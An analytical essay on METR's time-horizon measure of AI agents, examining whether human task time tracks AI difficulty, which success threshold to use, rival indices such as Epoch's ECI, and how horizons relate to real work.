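In the flat stretch, an agent with a 30-minute horizon does only a little better than one with a three-minute horizon, on both three-minute and 30-minute tasks. If human time were a good guide in this range, it would do far better on both, so predictiveness is poor there. Comparability fails too, because agents with horizons of 30 minutes and five hours differ by much more, although their horizons are also tenfold apart.

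Across METR's whole suite, human time strongly predicts how hard a task is for AI, but that may not hold for longer tasks. The curve could flatten again or steepen beyond the 30 hours that the suite covers, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show it. METR's best reported horizon on TH2, 27 hours, is already near the end of the range that Nguyen and Fithian could examine.

They also assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate. Their argument is only about how to convert human time into task difficulty.

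### Why METR's published trend survives

If the conversion isn't a straight line, METR's figures for mid-range agents should be inaccurate as time horizons, and they are. But they closely track the agents' ability (α) as estimated by Nguyen and Fithian. After Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the ability scores to put them in METR's units, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Their own corrected horizons were further from METR's than the ability scores were.

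In their model, an agent's horizon comes from

log₂ h = f⁻¹(αⱼ / β)

while in the straight-line model it is simply

log₂ h = αⱼ / β

The straight-line version omits the last conversion. αⱼ / β is nearly the same in both versions, because an agent's ability estimate depends on its results on every task and the flat stretch covers only some of them. METR seems to have estimated a general ability score, expressed in minutes, rather than the horizons it set out to estimate.

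The shape of the chart is still informative, because equal vertical steps on METR's logarithmic axis correspond to nearly equal gains in ability, even across the flat stretch. In this model, a given gain in ability raises the log-odds of success on every task by the same amount. The labels in minutes are less reliable. If the curve is right, an agent that METR places at ten minutes may not succeed half the time on ten-minute tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian say that such a figure shouldn't be called a time horizon.

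The match doesn't independently support METR either, because both sets of numbers come from the same runs on the same tasks. If companies have trained their models for this kind of task, both sets are inflated. The two sets might also stop matching on a suite with longer tasks, if difficulty there departs further from a straight line.

### Video clips and freelance prices

When METR looked at other benchmarks in July 2025, it left out of its main analysis any benchmark where task length predicted failure too weakly, which it defined as most models having a slope (β) below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, compared with 82% at 0.6, the typical slope on METR's own suite.

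Human time is a poor measure of how hard video questions are for AI. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its accuracy would drop to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which would not be a sensible time horizon to report.

Long videos may contain more irrelevant footage, so METR tested whether the amount of relevant footage affected success. It ran GPT-4o mini on a 3,000-question benchmark whose creators had marked the footage needed for each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

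Price was no better at predicting AI success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. There was no significant relationship between o1's success and a job's price. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that he still didn't know the reason.

These two results are weaker evidence against METR's measure than they look, because neither uses human time. A person can skip through a video, so its length may differ from the time they need, and a price also depends on what the client is willing to pay. The results are good reasons to time people rather than use a more convenient proxy.

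GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, allows a more direct test of whether human time predicts AI success. Human time seemed to predict which questions the older GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly, but not which ones Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and Gemini got most of them right. Some of the questions that strong models still miss may have wrong answer keys, in which case those misses are unrelated to how long the questions take people.

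*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, partly supports human time as a measure of how hard a task is for agents. Two annotators timed each task, and 76% of the tasks rated hard for people were also hard for agents, compared with 57% of the medium ones and 44% of the easy ones. METR's measure would predict this order, but agents can still often struggle with tasks that people finish quickly. Agents took more steps on tasks with longer human times. Their success also depended on how much the task required them to read the screen and interact with it.

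### A flat curve across ordinary jobs

The biggest challenge to the first assumption comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of office and other text-based work. The researchers started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete assignments for these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed.

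For each assignment, five models from a pool of 41 wrote answers of up to 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The graders also estimated how long the assignment would take a person. By July 2026, the researchers had 60,845 grades covering 6,648 tasks.

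The graders accepted 60% of the answers, and acceptance depended little on how long the task takes a human. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. When the researchers pooled METR's agents and fitted the same kind of curve, a tenfold increase lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08. Pooling strong and weak agents flattens METR's curve, so the difference from a single typical METR agent is even larger.

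| | Typical agent on METR's suite | Models in Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lost per doubling of human time | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Success on tasks ten times as long, starting from 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Rise in success that doubles the 50% horizon | from 50% to 65% | from 50% to 52% |

A slope of 0.08 is about a third of the minimum METR requires to calculate a time horizon, so these data don't qualify. In 11 of the 22 job families, the researchers couldn't detect any relationship between task length and success. In computer and mathematical jobs, the slope for a tenfold increase in task length was 0.29, barely steeper than the average, so the difference from METR's results isn't simply a difference between software and other work.

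The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds and theirs doesn't, but leaving out the shortest METR tasks only lowered the figure from 1.08 to 0.99. Bad time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Fitting each model separately still produced curves far less steep than METR's.

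They think that the kind of task matters more. Suppose a task has N critical steps, and one fatal mistake in any of them spoils the result. Suppose also that N depends on human time T:

N = N₀ × T^γ

When γ is large, long tasks are long chains of dependent steps, and success falls steeply with length. Debugging a large program is probably like this. When γ is close to zero, a long task has hardly more points where a mistake would be fatal than a short one does. A memo that takes a person two days because of the background reading may be like this, since a model can often write it from what it already knows. METR explains the video results in much the same way.

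This is a sensible account of when human time should work, but the study's design probably makes the curve look flatter than it is. Half of the assignments would supposedly take a person at least 2.75 hours, and a tenth would take at least 25 hours. An answer limited to 700 words probably could not contain 25 hours of most kinds of work. A grader who reads the answer is also unlikely to find every mistake that a colleague would find by using it, whereas METR's scoring programs usually run or check the result itself. The researchers reply that the word limit should have hurt the long assignments most, which would make the curve steeper, and that 84% of answers were shorter than 600 words. Those points address the concern about length, but graders could still have missed mistakes.

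The results still show why doubling times can't be compared across kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than the 131 days that METR reports for models since 2023. But when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in success rate is enough to double the task length. At 2.7 months per doubling, a model with a 50% success rate would reach about 59% after a year. On METR's suite, with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling every 131 days, it would reach 84%. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates because a shorter doubling time can accompany slower progress.

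### What would count as twice as capable?

Even if human time tracked difficulty perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much better one agent is than another. On TH1.1, the horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this gain of about 6 hours 40 minutes is larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. If capability is instead proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, the gain is about 8% of the progress since GPT-2.

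The second reading is easier to believe, but METR's data don't support it over the first. To say that AI capability is growing exponentially, or speeding up, you need a scale on which one unit is the same amount of capability at every point. Test results mostly rank agents without showing how much better one is than another.

The exponential growth in time horizons could even come from how the human times METR measured increase with task difficulty. These times might, for example, double with each equal step in difficulty. In that case, agents that improve by a constant amount each year would have exponentially growing horizons.

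The horizons can still be correct as measures of how long a job an agent can do, and that length matters in practice because employers pay for work by the hour. But a straight line on a logarithmic chart of hours doesn't prove that capability itself is growing exponentially. The ability score that Nguyen and Fithian recovered has a consistent unit, the log-odds of success, but it measures success on METR's tasks, and its relation to capability more broadly is just as unclear.

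### A capability score without human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human time altogether. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The formula is

logit(score) = a(C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores together. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, provided that other models' results link the tests they took.

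The index can cover maths, science and images as well as software, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate without paying anyone to be timed. But its scores are harder to interpret than time horizons. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a score means nothing on its own. A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity, which show some of these differences. Companies can also train for benchmarks, so Epoch AI warns that the index may overrate some models.

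Ho and colleagues found that capability scores from their method predict the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. The individual benchmarks they could test had a median R² of 0.62. This is some evidence that METR's horizons reflect more than skill at METR's own tasks, though almost any two measures of AI that rise over time will be correlated.

When Epoch AI launched the index, five points were worth roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady progress in ECI points appears as exponential growth in hours. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This assumes that scores on all benchmarks follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. A different shape could fit the scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale.

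This could affect the evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024, which Epoch AI found in both the ECI and METR's horizons. The same gain in ECI raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. By Epoch AI's estimates, a model whose ECI rises from 145 to 150 should improve from 49% to 59% on WeirdML but from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The ECI formula allows for this difference, but its accuracy depends on how well its assumed curve fits.

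Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around when companies began releasing reasoning models. METR's suite has a similar change in test type, from single-step questions to tasks with many steps. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the formulas allow for, steady progress would look like an acceleration on both measures. METR's doubling time is shorter when the single-step questions and the oldest models are excluded, as this explanation predicts, but a real acceleration would have the same effect. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of an acceleration than it first appears.

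### Putting the hours back

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) try to keep hours as an interpretable measure of task difficulty without timing people on every new benchmark. They estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then use METR's 170 original tasks to convert difficulty into human time. On those tasks, the logarithm of human time rises linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. They can then estimate a human time for any task that enough models have tried.

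Liu and colleagues checked these predictions on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the annotators' time bands and matched them better than guesses by two language models did. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the time the first human solvers took, though this excludes the challenges that no model had solved. The horizon they calculate for leading models doubles about every six months, close to METR's long-run rate.

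That is a useful saving when an attempt at one long task can cost thousands of dollars. But the hours still come from METR's baseliners, so any error in METR's times for long tasks carries over to the new benchmarks. The conversion also uses a straight line, which ignores the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. It is also surprising that the method passed the SWE-bench Verified check. The annotators' times for easy tasks were much shorter than those of METR's baseliners, so a method calibrated on these newcomers should predict longer times than the annotators gave.

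BRIDGE also can't test its assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. If agents keep failing a task because they put the cursor in the wrong place, BRIDGE will record it as a long task, even if a person does it in 20 seconds. Its estimates of human time therefore match AI difficulty by definition. BRIDGE can fill in missing times where tasks that take people longer are already known to be harder for models. To find out whether this holds in a new field, someone still has to time people there.

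## What success rate should the horizon use?

METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%, based on the same runs on the same tasks. The same agent can therefore be described as able to do more than a day of skilled work or only a little over an hour, depending on which figure is quoted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) used the 80% figure to describe the most advanced model available at the time.

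Critics of the chart, including Marcus, tend to prefer higher success rates. Witkin points out that the gains at 80% are much smaller, though he thinks people could read too much into those figures too.

### Why METR chose 50%

Toby Ord (2025) explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR chose 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate robustly. On a logistic curve, the success rate changes fastest with task length at 50%. Near 99% the curve is almost flat, so a tiny error in the measured success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot.

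A rough formula shows the size of the effect. If METR located a horizon using only n independent tasks of about the right length, the typical error, counted in doublings, would be

error ≈ 1 / (β√(n p(1 − p)))

where p is the success rate and β is the slope of the curve. With 20 tasks and a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would typically be off by a factor of 1.7, the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.9, and the 99% horizon by a factor of 13. To match the precision of the 50% horizon, METR would need 1.6 times as many tasks at 80% and 25 times as many at 99%. That is a strong reason to avoid 99%, but a weak reason to prefer 50% to 80%.

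Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the threshold affects the trend. From 2019 to 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the choice between them hardly changes the measured rate of progress. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess, but the agreement between 50% and 80% does not test whether the trend holds at 99%.

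### Which rate does a user need?

A success rate of 50% sounds useless to anyone who wants to hand over a job and forget about it. But it can be plenty for someone who can check the result quickly. Suppose a job takes a person T minutes, checking the agent's attempt takes c minutes, and the person does the job themselves whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of p, using the agent takes c + (1 − p)T minutes on average. This is less than T whenever

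p > c / T

When Kwa and colleagues gave agents real issues from one of METR's code repositories, the maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to review an attempt. For an issue that takes a maintainer 20 minutes, an agent would save time with any success rate above about 18%. For a five-minute issue, it would need 70%. (This ignores the time spent writing instructions, and it assumes that the reviewer catches every failure.)

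Agents need a higher success rate when their failures are hard to spot or do a lot of damage. Kwa has such jobs in mind when he says that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. At the other extreme, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative.

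Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate might suggest. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% chance on each would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. But GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying can raise its success rate on tasks of that length only to about two thirds. It solved another third every time, so a user who could identify those tasks in advance could rely on it for them, despite the 50% average.

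So no single threshold suits every use. It would help if METR could report several, each measured separately, but its data don't allow that.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

An agent's 80% horizon is calculated from its 50% horizon and its slope, so it depends on results on tasks of every length, including those the agent completes far less than 80% of the time.

This means that an agent can improve and yet have a shorter 80% horizon. Suppose a third of the tasks take people 3 minutes 45 seconds, a third take an hour and a third take 16 hours. An agent succeeds on 90% of the short tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the long ones. METR's method would give it a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. Its successor succeeds on 30% of the long tasks and does equally well on the others. The 50% horizon doubles to two hours, but the 80% horizon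 falls to about eight minutes.

The new agent is at least as good at everything, but its successes on the 16-hour tasks make the fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve predicts 86% success on the shortest tasks, where the agent actually scores 90%.

Kwa describes this problem in his January note for METR. He would prefer a more flexible curve that could fit the top and bottom separately. METR hadn't used one because it had too few tasks to estimate more parameters and wanted a method that was easy to understand. The method also had to be fast, since reproducing METR's analysis takes about 300,000 fits. METR had added the 80% horizon as a check on the 50% trend, and Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought".

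The choice of success rate may already have affected how people compare models. On TH1, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5's slope of about 0.58 puts its 80% horizon at 26 minutes, and METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes. The horizon therefore more than doubled at the 50% threshold but barely changed at 80%. Opus 4.5 might have been better at long tasks and no more dependable on short ones. But a shallower curve could produce the same figures even if Opus 4.5 was also somewhat more dependable on short tasks.

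Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined this sensitivity in the March note on modelling choices. When he counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 became shorter, but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. One of his alternative curves capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 or 200 attempts.

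For recent models, reasonable alternatives raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The table shows some results for Opus 4.6. The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes that METR published.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
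| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 50 minutes |

Errors in the human times also tend to make the 80% horizon too short. If a three-hour task has a recorded time of 20 minutes, an agent's failures on it will count as failures on a short task. Barry's best guess is that correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but he couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. METR's regularization mistake, which it corrected in March, had also made 80% horizons too short for all models.

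Barry then tested which curves best predicted results on task families he had left out of the fitting. The version in which all models share one slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared-slope version beat METR's standard curve on 11 of their 12 measures. Agents' slopes may differ, but METR has too few tasks to estimate the differences well enough to improve its predictions.

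If all the slopes are the same, though, the 80% horizon adds no information, because it is the 50% horizon divided by a constant, about five in Barry's fit. The apparent standstill at 80% between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would disappear, because the 80% horizon would have grown by the same factor as the 50% horizon.

### Are the 80% figures ten times too long?

In February 2026, Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by roughly an order of magnitude. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss calculated 0.8 minutes.

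Moss starts from the fact that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. An "80% horizon" could therefore mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard. He calls the first the typical horizon and the second the marginal horizon.

At 80%, the two horizons differ because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task. If its odds are seven times better on an easy one-hour task and seven times worse on a hard one, its chances are 97% and 36%. If the three kinds of task are equally common, it succeeds 71% of the time, so its marginal 80% horizon must be shorter than an hour. At 50%, the two horizons are equal, because the same differences in odds give chances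 of 88%, 50% and 13%, which average 50%.

Moss is right that the marginal horizon is the useful one, since someone with a new job to hand over doesn't know whether it will be unusually hard for its length. But he was wrong to think that METR reports the typical one. A METR researcher pointed out in the comments on the post that METR fits its curve to every run on every task. The success rates used to fit the curve therefore already include the easy and hard tasks at each length. METR couldn't produce the typical horizon this way, because it never calculates an average difficulty for each length.

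Moss accepted that calling METR's approach typical was a mistake. He still doubted that it gives the marginal horizon, because his own model does so only by averaging explicitly over the spread in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the horizon supports METR here. They define an agent's success curve as its average success over all tasks of each length, and the 80% horizon as the length at which this average crosses 80%. An analyst can estimate that average directly, without modelling each task's difficulty, as long as the curve has roughly the right shape.

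One of Barry's checks suggests that the shape of the standard curve isn't badly wrong at the 80% success rate. He estimated the horizon from the observed success rates at nearby task lengths, without assuming an overall curve. This put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as the standard curve. If METR's figure were ten times too long, Opus 4.6 would be failing a fifth of seven-minute tasks, and this method should have detected that.

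Barry also built a model that, like Moss's, allows for differences in difficulty, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because nobody had timed some of the tasks, and Moss treated errors in their estimated times as real differences in difficulty. This made the spread in difficulty look larger and the marginal horizon shorter. Barry measured the spread only on tasks that people had completed while being timed.

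Moss replied that doing this properly would require modelling the baseliners' individual times, and that with the public data, an analyst's prior assumptions would largely determine the 80% horizon. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single figure, but the evidence suggests an uncertainty of about a factor of two, and most of the alternatives in Barry's note make the 80% horizon longer.

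### A constant chance of failure

If METR's data can't fix the curve at high success rates, a theory of why agents fail might help. Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest one. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

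where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. It would hold if a task were a long series of steps, the agent had to get every one of them right, and its chance of failing was the same at each step.

Ord's model explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work, even if the longer task is just one day's work done twice. In the model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

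The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about 19 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 52 seconds. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about a year, and the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about four years.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise. For Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the model predicts 3.9 hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. METR's 80% estimate is 70 minutes, less than a third of the prediction. Even the alternative fits in Barry's note reach only a little over two hours.

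Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate against METR's data by adding one parameter, k, which lets the chance of failure change as a task goes on. This is the Weibull model, which engineers use for machine parts and medical researchers use for patients' survival. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, an agent's failure rate falls the further it gets into a task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9.

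That persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. Adding a parameter always improves the fit, but he was convinced because every model's k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that his first model was too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. The ten-minute estimate for Opus 4.6 at 99% is therefore probably too long.

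Hamilton interprets a falling failure rate as evidence that agents settle into a task and correct their mistakes. His data can't confirm this, because they record only whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes people, not when an agent went wrong.

Mixing easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in his original paper. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each half of the tasks, with a half-life of 16 hours on the easy half and one hour on the hard half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about three hours. From that, the constant-rate formula would predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the true figure is 40 minutes. For 12-hour tasks, the formula would predict a 6% success rate, but the true rate is 30% because the agent still completes many of the easy ones.

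An agent's repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail, which fits this explanation. A falling failure rate across the suite is therefore weak evidence that agents recover from mistakes.

Hamilton found an even lower k for people, 0.37, and suggested that people correct errors better than AI does. Mixing could also explain the lower k, since METR's baseliners differ in ability and in the tasks they tried.

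### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. Hamilton compared them on 14 models, and each fit better for seven. They give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but diverge quickly outside that range. The next table applies all three curves to Opus 4.6. The constant-rate curve uses only the model's 50% horizon, while the other two pass through METR's 50% and 80% horizons.

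| Curve | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 seconds |

The last column is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. METR fitted its curve mainly to tasks lasting minutes or hours, so we can't tell from it how often Opus 4.6 fails a task that takes 19 seconds. Ord reports an even larger gap for agents in general, with the Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

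Horizons at high success rates, such as 99%, could be measured directly with easier tasks. Kwa estimates in his note for METR that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, so a single band would need more tasks than the 228 in all of TH1.1. Three hundred is a reasonable minimum because an agent with a 99% success rate would pass that many independent tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time. A perfect score would therefore be fairly good evidence that the agent's true rate was above 99%. With 100 tasks, the same agent would get a perfect score 37% of the time, so a perfect score would be very weak evidence.

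The tasks have to be diverse because rare failures tend to have unusual causes. For example, if an agent fails only when a file has a strange encoding, it will look perfect on 300 tasks with ordinary files. Running the same few tasks thousands of times wouldn't help either.

Measuring a 99% horizon requires that almost none of the tasks be faulty. Suppose 2% have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions. An agent that would otherwise score 50% scores 49%, which shortens its 50% horizon by only about 5%. But even a perfect agent can't score more than 98%, so its 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa says that far fewer than 1% of tasks can have such errors. METR's current suite is unlikely to meet that standard, since METR had to revise 53 tasks when it moved to TH1.1.

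METR adds that measuring high success rates for current models would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. Even a good set of short tasks might not show how models do on long ones, since, as Hamilton warns, the two may differ in kind. He also estimates that telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

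It is reasonable to want a 99% success rate for many jobs, but METR's chart can't provide a horizon at that rate. Someone who needs that reliability would do better to test an agent on several hundred examples of their own work, where they know what counts as a failure and can choose the tasks that matter to them.

### People fail long tasks too

There is a good argument that a fixed threshold is too harsh on AI rather than too generous, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If the question is whether an agent can replace a person, requiring 50% success makes little sense on tasks where the person would succeed 20% of the time.

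METR's human baseliners had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues had expected something near eight hours, the longest that METR paid people to work on a task. Measured by 50% horizon, OpenAI's o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

Beyond that point, the baseliners' success falls slowly. Under Ord's constant-rate model, people with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would complete only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. In METR's data, the baseliners completed more than 20%. If their fitted curve continued to tasks that take a working month (167 hours), they would succeed about 7% of the time. An agent that completed 20% of these month-long tasks would then succeed almost three times as often as the baseliners, but its 50% horizon would still be well short of a month.

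One proposed alternative therefore drops the fixed threshold. It defines an agent's horizon as the longest task on which the agent is at least as reliable as people, which is the point where the two success curves cross. If the agent has horizon h and slope β, and people have horizon H and slope B, the crossing point t is given by

log₂ t = (β log₂ h − B log₂ H) / (β − B)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon, h, of 137 minutes and a slope, β, of about 0.58. The baseliners have a 50% horizon, H, of 98 minutes and a slope, B, of about 0.39. The two curves cross at about four and a half hours, nearly twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. If the horizon is defined as the task length where the curves cross, AI horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months at a fixed 50% success rate.

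When an agent's slope is close to that of the human baseliners, the denominator, β − B, is close to zero and the horizon becomes enormous. Claude Opus 4.5's slope, about 0.40, is close enough to theirs to give it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model released just before it in this comparison, has a horizon of 440 minutes.

The 845,000-year figure means that, on these fitted curves, Opus 4.5 was more reliable than the baseliners at every task length METR had tested. It isn't meant as a literal length of time. The result would be remarkable if the baseliners had tried as hard as employees do, but METR thinks the baseliners' horizon is artificially low, largely because METR's payment scheme rewarded them for giving up.

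The result also depends heavily on how well people perform. The baseliners' curve gives them a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people could manage 50%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from 845,000 years to 35.9 minutes, slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 39.4 minutes. The choice of curve matters too. In Hamilton's Weibull fits, according to Ord, the k of Opus 4.5 stays close to that of other AI models and well above the human value, so the near-match between its slope and the human one may just be noise.

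The argument for comparing agents with people still stands, but the crossing point is a bad way to do it. Comparing success rates at a fixed task length is much more stable. On 16-hour tasks, METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 about a 33% chance of success, compared with 22% for the baseliners. If people could really manage 50%, the agent would be 17 points behind instead of 11 points ahead, which would reverse the ranking but not change the result by a factor of billions.

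Nguyen and Fithian suggest a chart of this kind, without the human comparison. It plots each agent's predicted success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. Readers could look up the task length they care about and decide whether the success rate is good enough, instead of having to accept METR's choice of threshold. METR could add a line for human success at each length, but it would first have to pay people to keep trying until they finished or were truly stuck.

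## Do measured horizons match success on real work?

METR fits its success curves to tasks that a program can score, which it says are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents probably have shorter horizons on real work, but a constant gap wouldn't affect the doubling time. If the gap widens as agents improve, AI is becoming useful more slowly than the chart suggests.

### Messy tasks in METR's own suite

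Kwa and colleagues first looked for a widening gap in their own data. They scored the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features of real work that test tasks tend to lack. The factors include whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes during the work.

Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin stresses that no model completed more than 30% of the messiest half of tasks, while the best models of early 2025 completed about 50% of the whole suite. Messiness explains only part of that difference, because the whole suite also includes the easy SWAA questions.

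Success rose at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the task suite, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. That is evidence that the gap between messier and tidier tasks stays constant, but the suite covers only a narrow range of messiness. Even its messiest tasks are scored automatically, which real work rarely is. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work an AI would have to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

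They also read transcripts of failed runs to see what went wrong. In 12 of 31 runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. These counts aren't directly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given, both of which are common in ordinary jobs.

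### Code that passes the tests

A scoring program usually checks whether code does what the task asked. The maintainer of a real project also has to decide whether to merge the code and maintain it afterwards. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, lack documentation or break a convention that the tests don't cover. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

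Even a modest rejection rate can shorten a horizon a lot. If an agent passes the tests with probability p, and maintainers accept a share m of the passing solutions, its rate of usable work is m × p. To reach 50% usable work, it has to pass the tests with probability

p = 0.5 / m

With METR's typical slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon falls by nearly half if maintainers accept 80% of the solutions that pass the tests, and to less than a sixth of its length if they accept 60%. If they accept half or fewer, the agent has no 50% horizon, because even an agent that passed every test would produce usable work at most half the time.

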